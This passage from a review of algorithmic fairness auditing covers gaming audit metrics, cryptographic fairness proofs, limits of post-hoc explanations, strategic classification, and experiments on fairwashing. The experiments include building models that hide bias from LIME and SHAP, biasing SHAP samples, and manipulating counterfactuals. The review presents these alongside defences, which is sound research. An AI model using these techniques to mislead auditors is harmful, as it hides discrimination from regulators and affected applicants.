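Biswas and colleagues also tested a language model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass in 97% of the simulated audits, compared with 24% with the median and 3% with Auditopus. Auditopus failed only on the model with the smallest gap, 0.063, which passed in 20% of runs with 19 dishonest auditors.

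These results depend on how the attackers behaved. They recalculated their false counts in every round to bring the estimate as close to zero as possible, and Auditopus penalises sudden changes. An attacker who falsified the counts in the same way every round would look consistent.

In one of the simulations, the model predicted "physician" for 42% of the women and 57% of the men, a gap of 0.148. If two of 22 auditors reported "physician" for every woman and no man, the estimated gap would be (20 × 0.148 − 2 × 1) / 22 = 0.044, which passes the audit. This assumes that all auditors ask the same number of questions about each group and that their reports carry equal weight.

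Biswas and colleagues argue that a consistent attacker can no longer adjust to honest reports. But they also assume that attackers collude with the company, which could tell them the size of the gap in advance. The system also works only if dishonest auditors do not coordinate with one another and the company answers audit questions as it answers ordinary users. It therefore complements the defences against altered answers but cannot replace them.

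### Gaming a score without a false answer

A company that knows how an auditor calculates a score may be able to improve it without lying. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies audits of how much harmful content a platform recommends, for example to children. A platform can often show the same harmful post with different wording or a different caption, and the audit's classifier may rate one version as less harmful. If the platform recommends that version, its score improves but the content users see is just as harmful. Pymetrics could likewise have improved its published ratio by pooling positions, without falsifying any records.

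Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group versions with the same meaning and give every version the highest score that any version in its group receives. Switching between versions then cannot change the platform's score. They prove that this is the mildest rule that treats all versions alike without lowering the score of any of them. It also gives a ceiling on the harm:

harmful share of recommendations ≤ score / α + η

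In this formula, α is the lowest group score among the harmful groups, and η is the largest share of recommendations that could be mislabeled. If α is 0.85, the platform's score is 0.20, and all labels are correct, then at most 23.5% of recommendations are harmful. But if the classifier gives one harmful group a score of only 0.05, the formula gives a maximum of 400%, which is too high to be a useful limit.

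The auditor also cannot estimate η from the average error rate of its labels, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few mislabeled harmful posts.

In 500 simulated catalogues, a platform that maximised its own benefit at a score limit of 0.20 recommended only harmful content when the audit scored each version separately. The remedy reduced the harmful share to 11.6% on average. It also reduced the platform's benefit from 0.887 to 0.684 on an invented scale, which would give the platform a reason to resist the change.

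All the scores were synthetic. The guarantee covers only versions the auditor has already placed in a group. A platform could still game the score by creating new versions or by persuading the regulator to accept badly chosen groups.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness and of explanations

The defences described so far make cheating riskier, but a cryptographic proof can make some false claims practically impossible. A zero-knowledge proof lets a lender prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The lender first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of it. It then proves that this model meets a stated condition, and a regulator can check the proof without seeing the model.

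FairProof (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies individual fairness in neural networks. For Ruth, its certificate would show how much another applicant's details, including membership of group A, could differ from hers without changing the decision, but not whether the two groups have similar approval rates. OATH (Franzese and colleagues, 2025) certifies group fairness on the data that a deployer receives while the system is in use. ExpProof proves that the deployer computed a LIME explanation correctly from the committed model. That explanation can still describe the model badly, so ExpProof does not rule out every form of fairwashing.

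The main drawbacks are the computation and cooperation these proofs require. The deployer has to prove the model's arithmetic step by step, so larger models generally require more work. Godinot and colleagues warn that such systems may add substantial computation and typically need the provider's active participation. In 2025 Garcia Bourrée and colleagues described the approach as more intrusive and technically restrictive than their own, and said it was still awaiting adoption. A lender with a points table could probably manage the computation. A bank that rents a language model could not produce the proofs alone, because it doesn't have the model's weights.

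A valid certificate also doesn't show that the lender used the certified model to refuse Ruth. The lender could certify one model and run another for customers, and the proof would still be correct. To rule this out, the lender would have to prove for each decision that the committed model produced it from the applicant's actual data, and somebody would have to check those proofs.

Similarly, a proof can establish that approval rates are equal in a dataset, but not that the dataset resembles the lender's customers or records their groups correctly. OATH uses data from deployment, which gives the deployer less freedom to choose a flattering dataset, but a regulator would still need to know that the lender had not omitted or invented applications. Ruth could help check for omissions if her refusal letter carried a receipt that she could look up in the certified records. If her application were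 missing, she would have evidence that the certificate did not cover her.

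## Theory of explanations and of published decision rules

A cryptographic certificate can prove that a lender computed a LIME explanation correctly, but the lender still chose LIME over other methods. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such choices make post-hoc explanations unsuitable wherever provider and recipient have opposed interests. The main alternative, a model that anyone can read, needs no separate explanation, but applicants can game its rule.

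### Cooperative and adversarial explanation

A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it are in a cooperative context, because both want to know when the tool goes wrong. The company therefore has good reason to pick the most informative explanation method. Ruth and her lender are in an adversarial context. She might use her refusal letter to challenge the decision, so the lender benefits from giving reasons she can't contest.

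Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decisions have no single correct explanation, because there is no unique way to divide a score among inputs that interact. If they are right, an expert has no correct explanation to compare with the lender's. Lundberg and Lee's theorem identifies one division, but only for people who accept their three conditions, and it doesn't specify whom to compare the applicant with.

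### Four choices open to the provider

The provider can choose the explanation method. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then explained one person's prediction in four ways. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. Neither result is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Counterfactuals give the provider even more choice. In German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 bank customers, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

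Each method's result also depends on its parameters. LIME's depends on how many variants of the application it tries and how much weight it gives to distant ones. A counterfactual search's depends on how distance is measured. Ruth, for example, needs 15 more points. If the lender treats £1,000 and one year as equal steps, her smallest change is seven and a half more years in her job. The lender could instead count a typical difference between applicants as one step, such as £15,000 of income, £5,000 of debt or three years in a job. Her smallest change would then be £15,000 more income.

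Explanations also depend on the exact model, because equally accurate models can reach the same decision in different ways. On a dataset of diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) gave the same prediction 94% of the time, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions for a patient matched. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy.

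*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes this problem by proving that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof was checked with the software Lean. Suppose income and savings rise together, and two equally accurate models rely on one each. A ranking that is faithful to each model is unstable, because it changes when the lender switches between them. A ranking that stays the same misdescribes one of the models, and one that leaves the two inputs unordered is incomplete.

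Finally, some methods need reference data. SHAP compares an applicant with a reference group. In an artificial example by Bordt and colleagues, replacing one group with the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. Under US credit rules, Ruth's lender can also choose a comparison group, and a different choice moved her debt from the least important reason to the most important.

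### From ambiguity to uselessness

Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations in adversarial contexts are "either trivial or harmful". Their examples support the weaker conclusion that explanations vary, but don't show that a provider can always find one that is both convenient and plausible. The published figures also cover only a few people from small datasets.

A bigger gap in the argument is that several explanations can be true at once. Ruth could get her loan by earning £45,000, or by earning £39,000 and staying three more years in her job. If the lender tells her only one of these counterfactuals, she can still use it to reapply, provided that the lender keeps its rule. A single counterfactual is much less use to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because the lender will avoid any explanation that reveals it.

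A regulator could also remove much of the choice by fixing the method, its parameters and the reference data in advance. Bordt and colleagues object that no option is uniquely correct, but a convention can limit manipulation without being so, just as a fixed unit of analysis would for bias audits. The lender could still choose among equally accurate models, and it would know which explanation method to design a model against. Researchers have already built models in laboratory experiments to mislead LIME and SHAP.

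### Why Ruth cannot verify her explanation

A false explanation may be impossible to detect from one case. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. A person he turns away can check that she is wearing those shoes, but not whether he turns away everyone who wears them.

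Their proof assumes that the recipient sees only her own details, the decision and the explanation. Suppose the lender refuses Ruth because of her ethnicity. There is always some model that ignores ethnicity and would also have refused her, and the lender can explain that model instead. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only legitimate inputs would also refuse Ruth. The explanation she receives will therefore fit her details and the refusal whether or not it is honest.

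Two applicants who compare their applications and decisions can learn more than one applicant alone. If they match on every legitimate input and differ only on forbidden ones, but receive different decisions, the lender must have used a forbidden input. At least one such pair exists for every discriminatory model, but finding it could require searching every possible application.

Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data to estimate how many pairs a tester might need to search. They treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. Replacing all four with another customer's entries changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. They calculated that a tester would need about 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. If the pairs are independent, 107 would be enough, since 0.9575^107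 is just under 0.01.

Ruth could not submit that many applications, but a regulator could. The proof therefore rules out verification by one person with one letter, but the claim that it undermines remote explanation in general is too strong. Subtler discrimination would take longer to find. Changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27% of decisions, and detecting this would take an estimated 2,555 pairs. The lender could also limit the number of queries or recognise the test and answer it differently.

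Applicants might instead pool their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a LIME-type explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around one applicant. To check it, an auditor needs other applicants in the same region. Suppose an application has 20 inputs and Ruth's explanation covers half the range of each. If applicants are spread evenly, the region contains (1/2)^20 of them, or about one in a million. A pool of 10,000 letters would probably contain nobody else who could test her explanation.

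Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the smaller these regions are, the more data an auditor needs, and they note that the regions are often tiny in practice. Their result does not cover SHAP, whose explanations have no clear region. It also assumes that the auditor receives a random sample of applicants. An auditor who could submit many variations on Ruth's application would have an easier task.

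### When honest attributions mislead

SHAP can mislead Ruth even if the lender computes it honestly. If her letter attributes part of her shortfall to income, she will probably conclude that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such conclusions can be as unreliable as guesses.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. Ruth earns £30,000 and gets 45 points, while the average score is 55. Because income is the only input, SHAP assigns the whole gap of −10 to it. Near £30,000, the score might rise or fall by one point with each extra £1,000. Both are compatible with an average of 55, because the average also depends on the scores of people with very different incomes. Ruth would therefore see −10 whether a small pay rise would raise or lower her score.

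The theorem applies to attribution methods that meet two conditions. Under completeness, the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average. Under linearity, if a model simply adds a separate contribution from each input, each share depends only on that input's contribution. SHAP meets both, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks. The theorem also requires reference data that extend beyond the range of changes in question, and a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near Ruth and another way elsewhere. Neural networks usually qualify. For any way of using the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near Ruth,

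specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when that is correct. Both refer to the model on which the method does worst. Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 for each, and no way of interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still be useful on some models. With Ruth's points table, for example, anyone who knew the averages could work out the correct weights from her SHAP shares. But the problem also affects models that aren't contrived. For one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time, and their experiments on neural networks also gave results close to guessing.

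Their remedy is to test the model directly. The lender can run copies of Ruth's application with different incomes and see how the score changes. This takes extra calls to the model, but it answers Ruth's question of whether a higher income would help her.

### Testing decisions instead of explanations

These results are less of a problem for cooperative uses. An engineer who gets a misleading SHAP value while looking for a fault can run the model again and has no reason to hide the answer. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging and scientific research.

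In adversarial cases, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend an independent auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its parameters and training data. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions for discrimination. With the source code, the examiner could confirm that the lender ran SHAP properly, but not that SHAP was the right choice.

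This is good advice for a regulator investigating discrimination, although the lender may alter its answers to the test. Approval rates by group do not replace an explanation for Ruth, because they can't show her how to get a loan. Explanations can also expose a provider by contradicting its decisions, as happened to Dun & Bradstreet in Vienna.

### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the dispute by using interpretable models for important decisions. A post-hoc explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, or it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the recipient doesn't know which ones.

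An explanation can reproduce a model's results while relying on different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the fitted model did not show which of the three COMPAS used.

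Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate when the inputs are meaningful, such as the entries on an application form. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than a model with three rules based on age and past crimes. Long forms also lead to errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

The COMPAS comparison is strong evidence about predicting reoffending. The general claim is less certain because it rests partly on Rudin's experience with her own projects, and because scoring a form is easier to simplify than summarising bank statements. Rudin also points out that a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three simple rules.

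A published points table would solve Ruth's verification problem, because a score that didn't match the decision would prove that the lender had departed from its table. Publishing the table would not make it fair, as Amsterdam found with its readable model. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting. Strategic classification theory covers one such setting, in which applicants know the rule and try to exploit it.

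### Gaming a published cutoff

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The researchers model this as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule, and then each person changes their details if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The decision-maker tries to classify people correctly by their original details, so it has to anticipate the changes.

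Suppose applicants with a credit score of 600 or above are qualified, and everyone can add up to 50 points without becoming more likely to repay. A cutoff of 600 would let in unqualified people who start with scores of 550 to 599. A cutoff of 650 would keep them out, and every qualified applicant could still reach it, so the lender would make no mistakes even though its rule is public.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable. This means that the cost of changing from details x to details y has the form

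c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

so it depends on one value for the new details and another for the old ones. Buying books fits this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment improves them, under a similar conjecture. These are worst-case results, and a lender with a single score and known costs can find the best cutoff by simple arithmetic.

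### When gaming costs one group more

The arithmetic is harder to defend if groups differ in their ability to game the score. Suppose members of group A can still add 50 points, but members of group B, Ruth's group, can add only 25. Suppose also, for the table, that each group has one applicant at every score and that everyone who can reach the cutoff does so.

| Cutoff | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people refused | Total errors |
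|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | A: 550–599; B: 575–599 | None | 75 |
| 625 | A: 575–599 | None | 25 |
| 640 | A: 590–599 | B: 600–614 | 25 |
| 650 | None | B: 600–624 | 25 |

With a cutoff of 650, the lender is right about everyone in group A but refuses qualified people in group B who score 625 to 649. With a cutoff of 625, it is right about everyone in group B but approves unqualified people in group A. Setting the cutoff at 650 for group A and 625 for group B would eliminate these errors, but discrimination law usually prevents a lender from doing so.

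Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern is general. When one group's costs are higher, every sensible cutoff wrongly approves members of the advantaged group, wrongly refuses members of the disadvantaged group, or both, except in special cases where no one falls in the affected range. In this example the sensible cutoffs run from 625 to 650, because a lower cutoff would only add wrongful approvals and a higher one would only add wrongful refusals.

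The total number of errors is the same anywhere in that range, so a lender that weighs both kinds of error equally would lose nothing by choosing 625. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer would choose 650, even if it had no intention to discriminate, and that choice places every error on group B.

Qualified people who get the loan may also have to pay for it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to be accepted. Suppose adding a point costs £10 in group A and £20 in group B, and nobody will spend more than £500. These prices produce the limits of 50 and 25 points. For a qualified applicant who scores 620, the costs are:

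| Cutoff | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | £50 | £100 | £50 |
| 650 | £300 | £600 | £300 |

The applicant in group B will not pay £600, so the higher cutoff excludes her. Under broad assumptions about costs, Milli and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who gains accuracy by guarding against gaming also increases the social burden. They also prove that a higher cutoff widens the gap between groups when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. They recommend weighing accuracy against burden, which will often mean choosing a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that best protects the lender.

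The gap can grow even if raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff would require a larger share of them to raise their scores. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed how hard it was to change them. A field trial in Kenya has since measured how hard such changes are for real people. The theory also treats all changes as gaming, but a burden may be easier to justify if the changes make people more likely to repay.

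Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave some of its members worse off. In one example by Hu and colleagues, the decision-maker initially chose a cutoff of 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, which classified everyone in the disadvantaged group correctly. When it could pay part of that group's costs, its best strategy was to cover 44% of them and raise the cutoff to 0.546. Some qualified members of the group then failed, and those who still had to raise their scores to pass paid more despite the subsidy. Nobody in either group was better off. A lender could avoid this by promising not to tighten its standard when it offers the subsidy.

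### Secrecy and its alternatives

Lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Applicants who don't know the cutoff or the inputs cannot tailor their applications to them, so the lender can keep using informative inputs that would be easy to fake. Secrecy may also spare qualified applicants from having to meet an artificially high public cutoff. Hardt and colleagues accept that some decisions may need secrecy to be accurate, but they don't consider it a robust solution because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

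Leaked information about a secret decision rule may not reach everyone equally. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) discusses research in which unequal access to past decisions creates unfairness between groups. For example, if people in one group have more friends with loans, they can learn more about how a lender decides, so keeping the rule secret could increase their advantage.

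Secrecy can also reduce the lender's accuracy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule designed to resist gaming, and gives a condition under which this extra error is always positive. Suppose the lender sets a secret cutoff of 650 because it expects applicants to add 50 points. A qualified applicant with 610 points thinks the cutoff is 600 and leaves her score alone. The lender refuses her, although she would have raised her score to 650 if she had known the cutoff.

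Complete secrecy also rules out useful explanations. If Ruth's letter gives £45,000 as a sufficient income, it reveals part of the rule. A lender could show the full rule only to a regulator. This would limit gaming and still allow an independent check, but Ruth could no longer check the rule herself.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes audit risk as another way to discourage gaming. Suppose a loan is worth £500 to an applicant, and the lender has a one-in-four chance of discovering that she inflated her score. If discovery only means refusal, gaming is still worth £375 on average before costs, so many people will try it. If she would also lose £2,000, for example through exclusion from future loans, her average result is 0.75 × £500 − 0.25 × £2,000 = −£125. Nobody would gain on average from gaming, so the lender could publish a cutoff of 600 that qualified people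 in both groups already meet. This works only if the lender can afford checks that distinguish an inflated score from a real improvement.

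## Laboratory experiments on misleading explanations

A deployer that can choose among explanations will prefer a convenient one, but theory doesn't show how much bias it could hide this way. Researchers have measured this by taking the role of a dishonest deployer. They train a biased model on public data, produce explanations that conceal the bias, and record how much of it an auditor would still detect. None of these experiments involves a live system.

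The datasets are also small by commercial standards. COMPAS, ProPublica's collection of records on Florida defendants, covers about 6,000 people. The largest, Adult Income, covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. All are tables with at most about 100 inputs, far fewer than online lenders often use.

### Rule lists that hide a gap

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a group of people rejected by a company's model who demand to know how it works. The company keeps the model secret and instead offers a rule list, a short sequence of if-then rules that supposedly reproduces the model's decisions. The researchers' program, LaundryML, generates many such lists and scores each one on how often it disagrees with the model, how large a gap it shows between groups and how long it is. The company can pick the list that suits it best.

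Fidelity is the share of people for whom the explanation gives the same decision as the model. Hiding a gap between groups reduces fidelity. Ruth's lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. A rule list that showed equal approval rates would have to disagree with the model about at least 20 of the 200 applicants, so its fidelity could be at most 90%. A list that showed half the real gap could reach 95%.

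The researchers chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that showed at most half of the real gap.

| | Model's real gap | Gap in the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the lists' simplicity rather than the deception. To hide 0.072 of the gap on Adult Income, a list needs to differ from the model on no more than 3.6% of people, but this one differed on 9.2%. The COMPAS list was wrong about one defendant in four, so a careful auditor might reject it. A separate tool that ranks inputs by influence placed gender second in the Adult Income model but last in the rule list.

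LaundryML also explained individual decisions, using a rule list fitted to people similar to the person who complained. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions. When they gave the most weight to apparent fairness, the program found a list for every person that agreed with the model's decision. The women's lists showed no gender gap. If Ruth received such an explanation, it would match her refusal and look fair. The company would need little equipment, since the experiments ran on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

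### New people and updated models

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an auditor could expose a manipulated explanation by checking it on people the company had not prepared for. The experiments covered four datasets, four types of model, three types of readable explanation and four measures of fairness. The researchers built each explanation for one group of people and tested it on another group from the same dataset. Fidelity and the apparent gap were similar in both groups, so the auditor's check would miss most manipulated explanations.

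Misleading explanations were hard to detect from their fidelity. Explanations that showed less than half of the real gap still agreed with the model on more than 92% of people in Adult Income, 96% in a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 90% in Taiwanese credit-card data and 81% in COMPAS. Explanations that weren't built to hide the gap had only slightly higher fidelity. The credit-card result is less impressive than it looks, because the real gap in those models' approval rates was only two or three percentage points.

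Many of the explanations also matched models they were not made for. One made for a neural network matched it on 95% of people in Adult Income, and matched three other types of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading explanation. However, all four models had learned from the same data, so they would often agree anyway. A real update might bring new inputs or different customers, and the experiment does not show that the explanation would still match the model after such a change.

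Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the danger in advance by finding the smallest and largest gaps that explanations of similar fidelity can show. If lists with 90% fidelity can show any gap from zero to 20 points, the one Ruth's lender chooses is almost worthless as evidence of fairness. The range was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS.

### Checking the errors by group

Overall fidelity doesn't show which people an explanation gets wrong. The table compares two invented rule lists for Ruth's lender, each of which matches the model's decisions for 180 of the 200 applicants.

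| | Honest list | Fairwashed list |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approvals shown as refusals | 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Group A: refusals shown as approvals | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Group B: approvals shown as refusals | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Group B: refusals shown as approvals | 7 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Approval rates shown, A and B | 50% and 34% | 44% and 44% |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |

The honest list has the same error rates in both groups. The fairwashed list errs only by changing approvals to refusals in group A, and only by changing refusals to approvals in group B.

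*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to detect fairwashing. The method compares the explanation's error rates in the two groups and summarizes the differences as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. An explanation fails if the divergence exceeds a threshold. In one COMPAS test, the divergence quadrupled when the gap shown by a decision tree was halved.

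The threshold cannot be zero, because an honest but imperfect explanation of an unfair model also understates the gap. The honest list above shows 16 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that when the error rates are the same in both groups,

hidden gap = real gap × (1 + F − T)

where T is the share of the model's approvals that the explanation also shows as approvals, and F is the share of its refusals that the explanation shows as approvals. For the honest list this is 0.20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 0.04. Some of the gap stays hidden unless the explanation is perfect. An explanation that looks fairer than the model is therefore not enough to prove dishonesty.

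A company that knows about the detector can hide as much as the threshold allows. On COMPAS, one model had a real gap of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could present an explanation with no gap and still pass, while at 0.1 the smallest gap it could present was 0.107, half the real one. The paper's claim that an informed company can only achieve gaps above 10% therefore depends on a strict threshold, and a stricter threshold also leads to more false accusations against honest companies.

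Popoola and Sheppard are more pessimistic about explanations as evidence. They argue that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same reasoning to every group, because this depends on what the model would do if someone's group changed, which cannot be determined from past decisions without assumptions about cause and effect. The two positions are compatible, since a failed check can expose a false explanation even though passing it does not prove that the model is fair.

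The detector also has limited value for finding discrimination, because it needs the model's decision and the group of each person who complained, and a regulator could calculate the real approval rates directly from that data. It would mainly help the regulator decide whether to penalise the company for its explanation as well as its model.

### Harmless reasons from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query the model directly, which a reader of a rule list does not, but they query it with applications from people who do not exist. LIME changes Ruth's entries at random and could give her minus one year in her job. SHAP mixes her entries with other people's, which could produce a 20-year-old with 25 years' service. A model that treats such applications differently from real ones can discriminate against every real applicant and still look harmless, because the explanations then mainly describe how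 it treats the artificial applications.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models like this for three datasets. Their decisions depended only on race for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, a dataset on 1,994 US communities, and only on gender for German Credit. The table shows how often the explanations gave a harmless input as the main reason instead of race or gender.

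| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

For one COMPAS defendant, the manipulation changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to zero and its weight for an irrelevant input from zero to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to deceive than LIME. When the harmless behaviour depended on two inputs instead of one, the deception succeeded for only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. The shares SHAP assigns to inputs must add up to a fixed total, so they tend to spread over several inputs. Models built to deceive SHAP also discriminated less consistently. They made the intended biased decision in only 75% to 91% of test cases, compared with every case for the models built to deceive LIME.

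These models were crude, and each had the forbidden characteristic as an input. US lenders generally may not collect race, so they would be more likely to need to hide a stand-in such as postcode, a case the experiments did not test.

The deception works only if the model can recognise artificial applications. Slack and colleagues varied how well it did this, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses artificial cases or mistakes real ones for artificial. At low scores, both LIME and SHAP correctly identified race as the main reason. SHAP became less reliable from about 0.45, but only a model that recognised artificial applications very accurately could hide race from it completely. LIME stayed reliable up to a higher score than SHAP but then failed abruptly, and was very vulnerable above 0.8.

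The natural defence is better sampling, which means testing the model only on combinations of details that real applicants might have. The auditor would need good data on real applicants to do this, and the lender usually holds that data.

An auditor can also keep its choice of method secret. Models built to deceive LIME failed to deceive SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing LIME's settings made no difference. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the COMPAS results almost exactly, then combined the two methods by multiplying their scores for each input. The combination remained reliable until the model's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its reliability declined more gradually than LIME's.

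That is a small improvement, and the researchers tested it only on models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP separately. Multiplying the scores also has a drawback, because if either method gives race a score of zero, the combined score is zero too. A company that knew the scores were combined might need to deceive only one method. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would need a deception built for the combination, which they left for later work.

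### Biased reference data for SHAP

A company can also distort SHAP's results without changing its model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider an auditor who knows that approval rates differ between men and women. The company replies that the difference comes from legitimate inputs such as income. The auditor uses SHAP to estimate how much each input contributes to the gap. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of its records, and it chooses the sample to make gender look unimportant.

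In 46 trials on four datasets, manipulating the sample used by SHAP reduced the apparent weight of the sensitive input by a median of about 90% on the COMPAS and bank marketing data, and by about 50% on the Adult Income and the Communities and Crime data. If SHAP attributed 10 points of a 20-point gap to gender with an unmanipulated sample, a 90% reduction would leave one point attributed to gender and move roughly nine to other inputs.

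The auditor in these trials had the model's output for everyone, but the other details only for the sample. It used two statistical tests to compare the sample's outputs with those in the full data, and consistently failed to detect the selection. The same tests easily detected an earlier technique that altered the records. The new technique uses only genuine records, and calculating which ones to favour took 30 to 180 seconds.

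An easy defence is to have the auditor draw the sample. If the auditor picked 200 record numbers at random from each group, the company would reveal no more private data than before but could not choose the customers who suited it. It could still falsify their records.

### Counterfactuals with a hidden discount

Auditors sometimes compare how much people in different groups would have to change to get a favourable decision. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that pass this comparison but let a company recommend much easier changes to one group. The company slightly alters the details of people in that group before it searches for changes to recommend. In one illustration, adding half a year to a man's age made the recommended changes much easier.

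This is possible because common search methods start from the applicant's details, improve the answer in small steps and stop when no small step helps. They can therefore miss an easier solution that a search from a slightly different starting point would find. The manipulated models have many such solutions. The table gives the average required change found by the search method of Wachter and colleagues, scaled to adjust for the inputs' different units.

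| | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 35.7 | 5.7 |
| Favoured group, as the auditor sees it | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Favoured group, after the small change | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The advice became about 20 times easier to follow in the first dataset and 1.8 times easier in the second, with almost no effect on the models' accuracy. With three other search methods, it became between 2 and 4.5 times easier. The disguise was imperfect with one of those methods, where the averages for the two groups of communities were 49.6 and 42.6, a difference an auditor might notice.

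The search covered 99 input features for Communities and Crime but only seven for German Credit, and Slack and colleagues think the larger number made the manipulation easier. If so, a lender whose model uses thousands of features would find it even easier to hide advice that requires only small changes.

The researchers tested three defences on the communities data. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search reduced the favoured group's advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times. The manipulated model's accuracy also fell, from about 81% to 75%. The researchers count this as a drawback of the defence, but an honest company wouldn't lose accuracy, since changing where a search starts does not alter the model. Removing up to 40 of the 99 inputs from the search also eliminated the easier advice, with little effect on accuracy. Using a network a quarter of the size helped too, but it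 reduced accuracy from 80% to 72%, and this loss would affect honest companies as well.

All of this assumes that the company knows which search method the auditor will use, and that the method can miss the best answer. Anyone can find the smallest change in Ruth's points table by arithmetic, so her lender could not hide a discount there.

### Whether people believe misleading explanations

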